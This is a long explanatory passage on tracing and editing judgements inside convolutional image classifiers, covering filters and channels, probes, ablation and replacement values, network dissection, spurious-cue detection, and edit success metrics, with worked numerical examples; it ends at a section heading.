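# Locating and changing a judgement inside a convolutional network

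## What a convolutional network computes and what a location in it could be

A convolutional neural network is a program that turns an image into a list of scores, one for each class, such as "ski resort" or "airplane". It does this in layers, each of which multiplies numbers by weights and adds the products. A training procedure adjusts the weights until the scores fit the labels on a large collection of images. Such networks recognised printed characters in the 1990s, and they spread widely after one of them outperformed older methods on the ImageNet image collection in 2012, as Dumoulin and Visin (2016) recount in *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*.

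A network's weights come from training, so no document explains why it gives a particular score. Researchers who want to find out, or to correct one kind of error without retraining the whole network, try to trace the score or error to particular parts of the network, change those parts and check the result.

### From filter to channel

The basic part of a convolutional network is the filter, a small grid of learned weights. The network lays the filter over one corner of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel value beneath it, adds the products and writes the sum into a new grid. Then it moves the filter one step along and repeats.

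Suppose a 4×4 image has a dark left half and a bright right half, so that every row is 0, 0, 1, 1, and a 2×2 filter has −1, 1 in both rows. At the left edge, the filter covers four zeros, and the weighted sum is 0. One step to the right, it covers a column of zeros and a column of ones, and the sum is 2. One step further, it covers four ones, and the sum is 0 again. The output is a 3×3 grid with 0, 2, 0 in every row. This grid is called a channel, or feature map, and its high values mark where dark turns to bright. Many papers use "unit" or "neuron" for a filter together with its channel.

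A colour image has three channels and a deep layer may receive hundreds. Each filter then has a separate grid of weights for every incoming channel, and the layer sums the results. In the notation of *Machine learning development for quantum computing and neutrino physics* (2026), extended to C incoming channels, filter k produces at position (i, j) the value

$$Y^{(k)}_{i,j} = \sigma\left(\sum_{c=1}^{C}\sum_{u=1}^{h}\sum_{v=1}^{w} F^{(k)}_{c,u,v}\,X_{c,\,i+u-1,\,j+v-1} + b^{(k)}\right)$$

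where F holds the filter's weights, X the input, b is a learned constant (the bias) and σ is a simple non-linear function.

A layer with 512 filters produces 512 channels, and every filter in the next layer takes all 512 as input. A later filter can respond to a vertical bar by combining a dark-to-bright edge with a bright-to-dark edge beside it. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) studied the scene classifier VGG-16, which has 13 convolutional layers, the last with 512 filters. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, count 22,720 filters in ResNet-50, another common image classifier.

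### What happens between the filters and the class scores

σ is usually the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(x, 0), which replaces every negative number with zero. On a mirror image of the example, bright on the left, the filter gives −2 at the edge, and ReLU turns that into 0. The channel therefore marks only edges where the image gets brighter from left to right. Without a non-linear step such as ReLU, a stack of convolutions of any depth would be equivalent to a single linear map.

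Many networks apply batch normalisation before the ReLU. It subtracts a channel's mean, divides by its standard deviation, multiplies by a learned number γ and adds a learned number β (Ioffe and Szegedy, *Batch Normalization*, 2015). During training, the mean and variance come from the current batch of images. After training they stay fixed, so the step becomes one linear formula per channel. If the edge channel has a mean and variance of 1, with γ = 1 and β = 0, the values 0, 2, 0 become −1, 1, −1, and the ReLU turns these into 0, 1, 0.

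This detail matters for ablation, which means switching off part of a network. If β were 3, setting all of the filter's weights to zero would give (0 − 1) + 3 = 2 at every position, so the channel would still output a constant signal. Bau and colleagues avoid this by forcing the channel's output to zero. Shah and colleagues zero the weights, and they warn that ablation pushes the activations (the numbers in the channels) into a range that the network does not normally produce, rather than really removing the part.

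Pooling shrinks a channel by replacing each small window with its maximum or average, which also makes the result less sensitive to small shifts of the image.

In a residual network, or ResNet, a channel can combine the outputs of filters at several depths. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced this design, in which a block of two or three layers computes F(x) and a skip connection adds the block's input x back, channel by channel, to give y = F(x) + x. If a channel holds 1 at some position before the block and the block contributes 0.5, the channel holds 1.5 afterwards. Zeroing the block's contribution returns the channel to 1, not 0.

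At the end, many networks reduce each channel to one number by averaging over all positions, and a last layer turns these numbers into class scores. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, write the score of class c as

$$S_c = \sum_k w_k^c F_k, \qquad F_k = \sum_{x,y} f_k(x,y)$$

where f is the activation of channel k at one position and w is the weight of that channel for that class. (They write a sum over positions; an average differs only by a constant factor.) The edge channel above, with a 1 in each of three rows, has F = 3. Let a second channel have F = 1. If "door" has weights 2 and 1, its score is 7. If "sky" has weights −1 and 4, its score is 1. A function called softmax converts the two scores into probabilities of about 99.8% and 0.2%. VGG-16 has three fully connected layers at this point, so the path from its last channels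 to a class is less direct.

### What counts as a judgement

Here, "judgement" means a network's tendency to give a certain output for a certain kind of input. The network's arithmetic contains no sentence such as "ski resorts have snow". Such tendencies come in several forms.

The simplest kind of judgement is a class association: images with snow, mountains and chalets get a high score for "ski resort". Another kind is reliance on a cue. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) cites networks trained to recognise pneumonia that relied on hospital-specific metal tokens in the X-ray scans. This judgement concerns why the score is high, so a list of correct answers would not reveal it.

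A memorised label is narrower still. Large networks can fit random labels on ImageNet, which Alain and Bengio (2016) mention in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* as a hazard for their method. A network can therefore reproduce the wrong label of one mislabelled training photograph without having learned a general rule that produces it.

In a network that plays a game, the output is an action and the judgement can be a goal. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, examined a network with 15 convolutional layers that steers a mouse through mazes. During training, the cheese was always in the top-right corner region. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes to the corner. "Goal" here means a regularity in these choices, which can be measured. Mini and colleagues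 used three distances in the maze to predict whether the mouse would reach the cheese. Their predictions were 82.4% accurate, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would.

### The candidate locations

Such a judgement could be located in any of the following places, which differ in size and in what an editor could do with them.

| Candidate | What it consists of | What an editor could do with it |
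|---|---|---|
| Layer | All the filters at one depth | Retrain or rewrite that layer and freeze the rest |
| Channel | The activations that one filter produces | Switch it off, amplify it, or set its value at one position |
| A single filter's weights | The numbers that determine the channel | Change permanently which patterns activate the channel |
| Direction | A weighted combination of a layer's channels | Add or subtract a feature that no single channel carries |
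| Scattered set of weights | Individual weights from many layers | Zero or retrain those weights alone |

A change to activations lasts for one run of the network, whereas a change to weights persists in later runs. Mini and colleagues set a single activation, out of 32,768 in one layer, to +5.5, and the mouse often headed for the matching region of the maze.

The list also limits what a search can find. Shah and colleagues point out that one network can be divided into parts in several valid ways, from whole blocks down to individual weights, and that the researcher chooses how finely to divide it. A search that scores only channels will return channels, even if the feature lies along a direction.

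### Three meanings of "location"

A claim that part of a network "contains" a judgement can mean any of three things, each needing different evidence: the judgement can be read out from that part, the output depends on that part, or changing that part's weights alters the judgement.

The usual test for read-out is a probe, which is a simple linear classifier trained on a layer's activations while the network stays frozen. Alain and Bengio fitted probes throughout ResNet-50 and found that the error in naming the ImageNet class fell from 94% after the first block to 31% after the last. But when they probed a small digit-recognition network before any training, its random layers alone reduced the error from 8% to 2%. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) trained networks to classify images by one feature, such as shape, and could still decode the irrelevant ones,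 colour and texture, at better than chance. A successful probe therefore shows that information is available, but gives little evidence about whether the network uses it.

Showing that a network's output depends on particular channels requires intervening on them. Mini and colleagues identified eleven channels that seemed to track the cheese and replaced their activations with those from another maze. When the cheese was in a different place there, the most probable action at a junction changed in 40% of 200 mazes. When it was in the same place, the action changed in 11%. So the mouse's route depends on these channels, mostly through the position of the cheese, though the 11% suggests that they also carry something else.

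A toy classifier shows how the three can come apart. Let it have two final channels. Channel A is 1 if the bird in the picture has the shape of a waterbird and 0 otherwise. Channel B is 1 if the background is water and 0 if it is land. The score is

$$S = A + 3B - 2$$

and the network answers "waterbird" when S is above zero. A waterbird on land scores −1 and a landbird on water scores 1, both wrong. The type of bird can be read from A without error, yet A never decides the answer. B does. Now change the last layer's weights so that S = 3A + B − 2. All four combinations come out right, and neither channel has changed at all.

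The success of this edit also doesn't show that the judgement is located in the last layer. Tripling the weights and bias of the filter behind A and dividing those of the filter behind B by three would give identical scores without changing that layer. This works because multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive factor multiplies its output by the same factor.

Something close to this happens in real networks. Kirichenko and colleagues used Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto backgrounds that match the type of bird in all but 240 of the 4,795 training images. A ResNet-50 trained on data with 95% matching backgrounds scored 73.8% on the worst combination of bird and background. When the same birds were shown against plain grey, its worst-group accuracy was 93.7%. With no mismatched training images, the two figures were 38.4% and 94%. These networks were pretrained on ImageNet, which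 may account for some of their ability to recognise birds. In a second experiment, without pretraining, the researchers joined an easy digit to a harder picture of a coat or a dress. When the digit always predicted the label in training, the network got 0% on the worst group, but a linear classifier could still identify the garment well from the network's last convolutional layer.

Retraining only the last layer on a small balanced set greatly improved the worst-group results. *Complexity Matters* (2024) attributes the gain from such retraining to a large drop in the weight on neurons for the spurious cue (a feature that predicts the label in training but is not what the label is about), relative to the weight on other neurons. The retraining worked by changing how the network used its features, and the network already had most of the features it needed.

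Two papers on language models give a stronger warning, though they concern transformers and their numbers may not apply to convolutional networks. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) found that, after accounting for the choice of layer, a test of which layers a fact depends on explained at most a further 3.2% of the variation in editing success. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) optimised edits at 16 attention heads (small components of a transformer) that a probe had linked to truthfulness. These edits worked about as well as tuning the whole model, but edits at 16 randomly chosen heads often did too.

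### Local and distributed representations

All of this is easier if each feature has its own channel. Suppose a layer has two channels to represent snow and water. In a local representation, snow gives the activations (1, 0) and water gives (0, 1). Switching off the first channel removes snow without affecting water.

In a distributed representation, each feature involves many channels and each channel serves many features. For example, snow might give activations of (2, 1) in two channels, water (1, 2), and both together (3, 3). A later layer can recover the amount of snow as (2a − b)/3 and the amount of water as (2b − a)/3, where a and b are the two activations. Switching off the first channel on a picture of snow changes (2, 1) to (0, 1). The snow reading then falls from 1 to −1/3, and the water reading rises from 0 to 2/3, although the picture contains no water. Subtracting the vector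 (2, 1) instead would remove the snow without changing the water reading, so snow still has a location in the layer, but it is a direction rather than a single channel. Removing one feature without affecting others is harder under superposition, where a layer stores more features than it has channels.

Trained networks are also redundant, so an editor who finds one copy of a feature may leave the rest in place. Bau and colleagues found several units in one layer of VGG-16 that matched "airplane". In the maze network, Mini and colleagues could steer the mouse somewhat better by changing all eleven cheese channels than by changing one, and better still by moving the cheese itself, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese's location.

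For each judgement, the evidence has to establish whether the judgement depends on a set of parts small enough to list, and whether those parts can be changed without disturbing the network's other judgements. It also has to establish whether other sets of parts would meet both conditions equally well.

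## Stating the judgement and the wanted change

The complaint "the network relies on the background" is too vague to test. It leaves open which classes are affected, which backgrounds matter, how large the effect is and what the network should do instead. A testable version needs a number to measure, a set of images on which that number should change, and a set on which it should not.

### The margin, the two sets and paired images

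Shah and colleagues use the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any wrong class. Unlike accuracy, the margin can change without the answer flipping. Suppose a photograph of a croquet ball on grass scores 6.0 for "croquet ball" and 4.5 for "golf ball", the highest-scoring wrong class. The margin is 1.5. If gravel replaces the grass, the scores become 4.9 and 4.6, so the margin falls to 0.3, though the answer is still right. With sand, the scores are 4.2 and 4.6. The margin is then −0.4, and a negative margin means the answer is wrong.

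The target set contains the images on which the network's behaviour should change. In this case, those would be croquet balls on gravel, sand or carpet. The reference set contains the images on which behaviour should stay the same, which would be croquet balls on grass and a sample of other classes.

Photographs of croquet balls on gravel may also differ from the usual ones in lighting or distance, and either could lower the margin. Paired images avoid this problem because they are two versions of one image that differ only in the feature under study. *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules* (Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues, 2021) extends the pair to three versions to test CLIP, a model that matches images with text. A piece of paper with "iPod" written on it was known to make CLIP classify household objects as iPods. The researchers photographed six objects, including a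 teapot and a mug, in three states: bare, with a blank piece of paper, and with the word on the paper. CLIP classified the objects with blank paper correctly, so the word caused the errors, not the paper.

### Which images each wish needs

The target set for correcting one error is a single image. When Shah and colleagues wanted a ResNet-50 to stop labelling a photograph of a ballpoint pen "keyboard", they used that photograph as the target and a small random sample of ImageNet as the reference. We can't tell from one image whether the edit fixed a general mistake, so any wider claim requires testing on more images of the same kind.

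When the goal is to make a network forget a class, the target set holds images of that class and the reference set holds images of other classes. The margin on the target set should now fall. Shah and colleagues did this with the class "chain-link fence".

Making a network ignore a spurious cue requires images in which the cue and the label disagree, and these are rare in the training data almost by definition. For Waterbirds, Shah and colleagues used 20 training images from each combination of bird and background. In another experiment, they added a blue square to half of the "airplane" training images, then used ten pairs of images with and without the square to choose which filters to switch off. For CLIP, Santurkar and colleagues needed only one pair, such as a photograph of a teapot with a paper reading "iPod" and the same photograph with a white patch over the word. The reference set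 should include images of real iPods, because the edit should not stop the network from recognising them.

The last common change is to make the network treat a new appearance as a familiar one, for example a snowy road as a road. Santurkar and colleagues took one ImageNet picture of a police van, marked the road by hand, replaced it with a snow texture, and paired the altered picture with the original. They tested the edit on real photographs of seven other classes in snow, such as school buses and fire trucks, with about 20 per class (nine for traffic lights). They caution that this edit might be inappropriate if snow is essential for recognising some other class, so skiing pictures belong in the reference set.

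### Restyling one concept at a time

In all these cases somebody already suspected the cue. Santurkar and colleagues also built a pipeline that tries out many candidate cues on an existing dataset, without new labels or training:

1. Segment. A network trained to outline objects marks the pixels that belong to a concept such as grass. They used two such networks, which cover 182 and 1,230 concepts. A concept counts as present if it fills at least 100 pixels, out of about 50,000 in an ImageNet picture.
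2. Restyle. A style-transfer network redraws the marked pixels in another texture, such as snow, gravel or wood. They chose 14 styles, with three example textures for each.
3. Measure. The classifier's accuracy on the restyled images, minus its accuracy on the originals, gives the effect of that concept on each class.

Restyling grass reduced a VGG16's accuracy by 25% on "croquet ball" but did not change it on "collie". Both are among the classes in which grass appears most often, so a concept can be common in a class's images without the classifier depending on it. The pipeline can also list the concepts that matter for a single class. "Groom" depended on dresses, "race car" on roads, and "tench", a fish that anglers often pose with, on people.

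Some large drops in accuracy do not indicate a fault in the classifier. For example, restyling "dog" in pictures of poodles removes what distinguishes a poodle from a terrier. When Santurkar and colleagues turned their findings into test cases for editing weights, they therefore removed by hand every concept-class pair in which the concept overlapped significantly with the class object: "dog" or "bird" for particular breeds and species, and "person" for clothes such as "suit". This exclusion depends on a human decision about what a label means. From the remaining pairs, they kept concepts that affected at least three classes, appeared in at least 20% of each class's test images and lowered accuracy on those images by at least 15%.

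The size of a drop also depends on the replacement. Giving plants a floral texture hurt accuracy on "damselfly" 15% more than making them snowy. Some of the effect may come from restyled patches looking odd, although the result for collies shows that restyling doesn't harm every class. More fundamentally, the pipeline can only test concepts that the segmentation networks can outline.

### What a heatmap over the image leaves out

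A heatmap needs no list of concepts. It colours each pixel by its contribution to a class score. One way to compute it is layer-wise relevance propagation, which Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, used to audit image classifiers. The method starts with the class score and passes it back layer by layer, dividing each unit's share among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed:

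$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}} R_j$$

Here R is the share, called relevance, and z_ij is the contribution of unit i to unit j in the next layer. The total stays constant, so the pixels' relevances add up to the score.

The "door" score of 7 from the previous section came from an edge channel (2 × 3 = 6) and a second channel (1 × 1 = 1). The edge channel was active at three positions, one above the other, so each receives a relevance of 2. Leaving batch normalisation aside, each position passes 1 to each of the two bright pixels under the filter, because the dark pixels are 0 and contributed nothing. The positions overlap, so the four bright pixels along the edge receive 1, 2, 2 and 1. If the second channel's relevance of 1 lands on the top pixel, the heatmap becomes 2, 2, 2, 1. It then shows the same value for the top two pixels, although the top pixel's relevance comes from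 both channels and the next pixel's comes only from the edge channel.

A heatmap shows where in the image the evidence lies but not where in the network the judgement is made, because the last step adds up all the relevance that arrives at a pixel, whichever channel it came through. A variant described in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) keeps some of the information about channels by passing relevance only through selected ones, which gives a separate heatmap for each selection. These heatmaps still measure only contribution, and testing whether the output would change without those channels requires an intervention.

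The same caution applies to pixels. Lapuschkin and colleagues studied a Fisher vector classifier, an older type of model, and found that its heatmaps for "horse" centred on the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures in the dataset had a source tag. They then compared images with and without the tag. Cutting it out of a horse picture weakened the "horse" score considerably, and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the answer from "car" to "horse". They also trained a deep neural network on the same task, and its output hardly changed when they removed the tag.

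A few good heatmaps don't prove that a network ignores an unwanted cue. Delzer and Bender point out that many images don't contain the cue, so their heatmaps look sound even if the network relies on it in other images. Heatmaps also make it hard to tell apart cues that fill the whole picture, such as a colour cast and a background texture, because they highlight the same pixels for both.

### Cues that nobody suspected

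Spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy, addresses the first of these problems by comparing many heatmaps at once. Lapuschkin and colleagues compute a heatmap for every image of a class, shrink the heatmaps to a common size and group similar ones with spectral clustering. This technique links the heatmaps in a network according to their similarity, and a large gap between successive eigenvalues of that network indicates well-separated groups. A person then inspects the groups.

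For the Fisher vector model, SpRAy produced four groups of horse pictures: horse and rider, hurdles and other riding equipment, and the source tag in portrait and in landscape format. For the deep network, it revealed that part of the evidence for "aeroplane" lay in the padding at the image borders. The researchers had added this padding to make the pictures square, and in aeroplane pictures it was mostly plain blue. They had missed this evidence earlier when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

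Delzer and Bender's retest of SpRAy is less encouraging. They trained ResNet-18 networks on small datasets with a known spurious cue and checked whether SpRAy could sort the images by that cue. When the cue was background brightness, almost all the labels were right. When the cue was the boldness of a watermark on photographs of faces, SpRAy put 30 unsmiling faces in a group that should have held ten, and only 20% of them belonged there. When the cue was gender, in a task about blond hair, they got no usable labels. Automatic clustering almost never worked, so they drew the groups by hand on two-dimensional maps of the heatmaps, a use of SpRAy that *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) had introduced. They knew which cue to look for, and they doubt that someone who didn't could have repeated the result.

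Two of these failures were arguably discoveries. In one dataset of tissue images, the heatmaps clustered around a black bar that happened to appear in only one class, and in the blond-hair task they clustered by background colour. A cluster is a good reason to test the cue with paired images, but finding no cluster is only weak evidence that the network uses no such cue.

Several newer methods describe candidate cues in words. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model that can generate and edit images. The language model proposes a cue, generates images of the object with and without it, and revises the proposal if the tested model's scores for the two sets are too close. The paper reports that YOLOv8, an object detector, relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians.

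To measure how often such findings are right, Li and colleagues built 130 test models that lower a detector's score whenever a chosen attribute is missing. They built ten more with two planted attributes each. The agent found both attributes in four of the five models where a high score required both. It found both in only one of the five where either was enough, probably because it stopped after finding the first. A network may therefore keep making the same error after one cue is removed if a second cue is enough on its own. The agent also did worse on unusual associations, which Li and colleagues attribute partly to the language model's priors.

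Other methods start from the dataset. *SPELUNKA* (2026) captions every image, extracts the objects, attributes and settings from the captions, and tests which of them a vision-language model wrongly associates with the target. *S²COPE* (2026) describes a concept generator for skin-lesion photographs, in which coloured calibration patches tend to accompany benign lesions. Without any information about the patches, the generator produced phrases such as "green circular patch". The researchers then filtered out images with these artefacts and retrained the classifier's last stage. Before retraining, inserting a patch caused errors on 74.9% of the malignant images that the classifier had got right. Afterwards the figure was 59.9%, so most of the patches' effect remained even though the cue had been identified.

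*Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) makes the paired images automatically. A generator alters an image until the classifier's answer changes, and a teacher judges whether the true class has changed too. If it hasn't, the pair exposes an error that nobody had to specify in advance.

Vision transformers process an image as a set of patches. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) removes one patch at a time and checks whether the important ones lie inside the object's bounding box. Reliance on cues outside the box varied substantially with the training method, even for the same architecture. A convolutional network can't skip a patch, so something has to fill the gap, and the filling may affect the score.

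### Two measures of success

Once the sets are fixed, an edit needs a pass mark. Santurkar and colleagues use the percentage of errors corrected:

$$\frac{N_{pre} - N_{post}}{N_{pre}}$$

N_pre and N_post are the numbers of transformed images that the network gets wrong before and after the edit. Both numbers include only images that the network got right before the transformation, because the edit can't be expected to repair unrelated mistakes.

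Suppose a network correctly classifies 80 of 100 pictures of vehicles on roads. With snow on the road, it gets 30 of those 80 wrong, so N_pre is 30. If 12 are wrong after the edit, the result is (30 − 12)/30 = 60%. If 36 are wrong, the result is −20%, because the edit caused more errors than it fixed. This is a net figure, so 12 remaining errors could mean 18 repairs, or 20 repairs and two new mistakes. It also doesn't cover any other images, so Santurkar and colleagues separately rejected settings that lowered overall test accuracy by more than 0.25%.

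Shah and colleagues define success through the size of the change in the output f, here the margin. An edit is (ε, δ)-effective if

$$\mathbb{E}_{R}\,|f_{after} - f_{before}| \le \epsilon \quad\text{and}\quad \mathbb{E}_{T}\,|f_{after} - f_{before}| \ge \delta$$

where E_R and E_T are averages over reference and target images. The researcher chooses ε and δ. Let them be 0.2 and 1.0, with three images in each set:

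| Set | Margins before | Margins after | Average absolute change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | −1.0, −0.4, −2.0 | 0.5, 0.2, −0.2 | (1.5 + 0.6 + 1.8)/3 = 1.3 |
| Reference | 3.0, 2.0, 0.1 | 2.9, 2.0, −0.1 | (0.1 + 0 + 0.2)/3 = 0.1 |

The edit meets both conditions, but the network still gets the third target image wrong, and it now also gets the third reference image wrong, which it previously got right by a narrow margin. Because the formula uses absolute values, an edit that lowered all the target margins by the same amounts would also pass. An editor who wants to correct errors therefore has to check the direction of the change and count the answers that flipped in both sets.

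## Finding channels by inspecting them and switching them off

The last convolutional layer of VGG-16 has 512 channels, few enough to examine one by one. Researchers compare a channel's activations with the objects in the images to see what it responds to, and switch the channel off to see whether the network's answers depend on it.

### Labelling a channel by its overlap with a concept

Network dissection is a procedure that labels channels automatically. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, introduced it with a collection of images in which people had outlined more than a thousand concepts. In their 2020 study of a scene classifier, Bau and colleagues replaced these hand-drawn outlines with the output of a segmentation network. The later version has five steps:

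1. Run the classifier on a set of images, record the channel's activation at every position and enlarge the channel's grid to the size of the image.
2. Find the threshold that only 1% of the activations exceed, counting all positions in all images.
3. Mark the region above the threshold in each image.
4. Compare the marked regions with the outlines of each of 1,825 concepts, which include objects, parts of objects, materials and colours.
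5. Label the channel with the concept that overlaps best, and discard the label if the overlap is below 4%.

The measure of overlap is intersection over union, or IoU:

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap C|}{|A \cup C|}$$

where A is the set of positions at which the channel exceeds its threshold and C is the set of positions that the concept covers, both over all images.

Ten images with 10 × 10 positions each have 1,000 positions in total, so the channel's top 1% is ten active positions. If airplanes cover 20 positions, and eight of the active positions lie on airplanes and two on a white van, the union is 10 + 20 − 8 = 22 positions and the IoU for "airplane" is 8/22, or 36%. If 150 positions are white, including all ten active ones, the IoU for "white" is 10/150, or 7%. The channel gets the label "airplane", although all ten of its active positions are white and only eight lie on airplanes.

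The measure thus favours concepts that cover about as much area as the active region, which is always 1% of the total. A concept that filled more than a quarter of all positions could never reach an IoU of 4%, even if the channel responded to nothing else. For the same reason, a good detector can have a low IoU. In the scene classifier, channel 150 of the last convolutional layer matched "airplane" with an IoU of 9.0%. But when Bau and colleagues used the channel's highest activation to separate ImageNet's two airplane classes from its other classes, the balanced accuracy was 85.6%. This is the average of the accuracy on airplanes and the accuracy on everything else, so guessing gives 50%. The classifier's training labels included "airfield" and "hangar" but not "airplane".

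They found channels across the whole layer that matched 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. The segmentation network's mistakes carry over into these labels. Its outlines of objects had an average IoU of 23.4% with the correct ones. The labels also depend on the list of concepts. For example, the procedure in the 2017 paper gave the label "crosswalk" to a channel that a person had described as "horizontal lines".

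Bau and colleagues had people check the 2017 labels on AlexNet, an older network with five convolutional layers, using only channels that people had been able to describe. In the last convolutional layer, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels, compared with 91% of labels that other people had written. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. The automatic labels did worse there because the list had too few words for simple colours and textures.

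The same paper tested whether single channels are better to inspect than other directions in a layer. The researchers applied a random rotation to AlexNet's last 256 channels, which turned each one into a weighted combination of all of them. The rotation loses no information, because the next layer could reverse it and produce the same class scores. Yet the rotated channels matched 80% fewer distinct concepts than the original channels. Single channels are therefore much better places to look for nameable concepts than random directions, although a carefully chosen direction might be better still.

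### Twenty channels for a ski resort

Labelling a channel doesn't show that the network uses it. To test whether it does, Bau and colleagues took a VGG-16 that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene and forced channels in its last convolutional layer to output zero. They did not change or retrain the rest of the network.

They measured two kinds of accuracy. All-class accuracy is the share of photographs for which the network picks the right scene out of 365. Guessing would give 0.27%. Ski-resort accuracy is the balanced accuracy of telling ski resorts from all other scenes. A network that never answered "ski resort" would score 50%, since it would get every ski resort wrong and every other scene right.

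They first switched off each of the 512 channels on its own and ranked the channels by how much ski-resort accuracy fell on the training images. They then switched off groups of channels and measured the effect on other images, so that quirks of the test photographs could not affect the ranking.

| Channels switched off | Ski-resort accuracy | All-class accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
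| The 4 most important | 64.0% | not given |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The four most important channels had the labels snow, mountain, house and tree. The ranking did not use the labels, so the agreement between them supports both.

The result was similar for the other classes. When the researchers switched off the 20 most important channels for each of the 365 classes, the accuracy for that class fell to 53.0% on average. Switching off the other 492 instead lowered it by only 3.6%. Most of this layer's contribution to separating one kind of scene from the rest therefore comes from about 20 channels.

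The 20 channels get their input from the 12 earlier convolutional layers, which remained intact, so this result does not show that the judgement depends on only 20 channels in the whole network. Ranking channels one at a time can also overlook two channels that duplicate each other, because switching off either one alone changes little.

Other classes also use the 20 channels. The test set had the same number of photographs for each of the 365 classes, so getting every ski resort wrong could lower all-class accuracy by at most 100/365, or 0.27, percentage points. Switching off the channels lowered it by 0.7 points, so other classes must have lost accuracy too. Bau and colleagues found that different classes rely on different, overlapping combinations of channels. The channels that were important to many classes also matched their concepts best, whereas those important to one class or none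 were harder to interpret. The channels with the clearest labels are therefore often ones that an editor cannot change without affecting other classes.

Switching off a channel can greatly harm other classes even when average accuracy hardly changes. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, switched off a channel that responded to beds in an AlexNet trained on scenes. Accuracy across all classes went from 50.6% to 50.4%, but it fell by 23 points for "youth hostel" and by 15 points for "bedroom". Switching off a waterfall channel lowered accuracy by 50 points for "waterfall" and also harmed "fountain" and "hot spring". An editor who wanted to change only the judgement about waterfalls would have to check the other two classes.

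Zhou and colleagues also compared removing chosen channels with removing random ones. For each class, they repeatedly removed the channel whose loss further reduced accuracy on that class the most. Removing five channels this way lowered the class's accuracy by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing the same number of random channels made almost no difference.

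A different kind of evidence comes from adversarial examples, which are images with changes too small for a person to see that make a network give a wrong answer. Bau and colleagues altered a picture of a ski resort in this way until the classifier called it a bedroom. Activations fell in the channels for snow, mountains, houses and trees, and rose in those for beds, heads and sofas, which the picture did not contain. Across 1,000 altered images, the channels that changed most were the ones that ablation had ranked as important to the original class or the false one.

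In all these experiments on classifiers, researchers selected channels by their effect. Bau and colleagues also tried selecting them by label, in a convolutional network that generates pictures of churches. They set the 20 channels that overlapped best with trees to zero. The area of trees fell by 53.3%, and the buildings stayed intact. The channels labelled as trees did help draw trees, but nearly half of the tree area remained, so channels outside the 20 must also contribute.

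### What to put in a channel's place

Switching a channel off means replacing its activations with other values, and the choice of values affects the result. The usual choices are zero, the channel's mean over many images, and the channel's activations on another image.

In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) distinguish two ways that replacing a channel's values can harm a network's performance. Deletion is the loss of the information the channel carried about the image, and spoofing is the introduction of false information by the new values. Spoofing can make the network treat the image as a different one, or give later layers a combination of signals that never occurred in training. A researcher who wants to know what a channel contributed needs the effect of deletion alone, but the measured drop in accuracy includes both.

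Suppose a snow channel is 0 on half of all images and 10 on the other half. Replacing its activation with zero gives later layers the signal of a picture without snow. Replacing it with the mean gives them 5, a value that no image produces. Replacing it with the activation from another image always gives a realistic value, but half the time that value is 10, which signals snow even when the picture shows a beach. For a brightness channel that varies between 4 and 6, the mean of 5 is an ordinary value, while zero is far outside the normal range.

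| Replacement | When it works well | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | The channel is often zero anyway | Overstates the importance of a channel that is never near zero |
| Mean | The channel's values lie close together | Creates a half-strength signal that no image produces |
| Activations on another image | The researcher averages over many images | Inserts features of the other image |
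| Activations on a paired image | The pair differs only in the feature under study | Misses whatever the two images share |

Experiments disagree about which replacement does the least harm. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) compared zero with the mean in convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. Zero did significantly less damage as the number of ablated channels grew, probably because ReLU already sets many activations to zero, so later layers have often received zeros in training.

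In GPT-2 small, a language model without this property, the order was reversed. Li and Janson searched for the constant value that harmed the model least when it replaced a component's output. For the median component, this "optimal" constant did 11.1% as much damage as zero, 33.0% as much as the mean and 17.7% as much as values from another input. The optimal constant carries no more information about the input than zero does, so they attribute the whole difference between those two to spoofing. By that measure, about nine-tenths of the component's apparent importance under zero was an artefact.

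The choice of replacement value also changed which components looked important. Li and Janson compared each ranking with the ranking from paired inputs, which they consider the best of the earlier methods when suitable pairs exist. The rank correlation was 0.59 for zero, 0.83 for the mean and 0.91 for the optimal constant. These numbers come from one task in one transformer, and results may differ in convolutional networks.

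Spoofing is probably a minor problem in the ski-resort experiment. If setting 20 channels to zero had disrupted the network generally, accuracy on other scenes would also have dropped sharply, but accuracy across all classes fell by only 0.7 points. The test with 492 channels set to zero is harder to interpret because no photograph produces such a state.

Repeating the test with a second replacement value is one safeguard. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), a study of language models, uses zero in its main experiments, calls that value arbitrary, and reruns them with the mean.

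### Channels that follow the cheese

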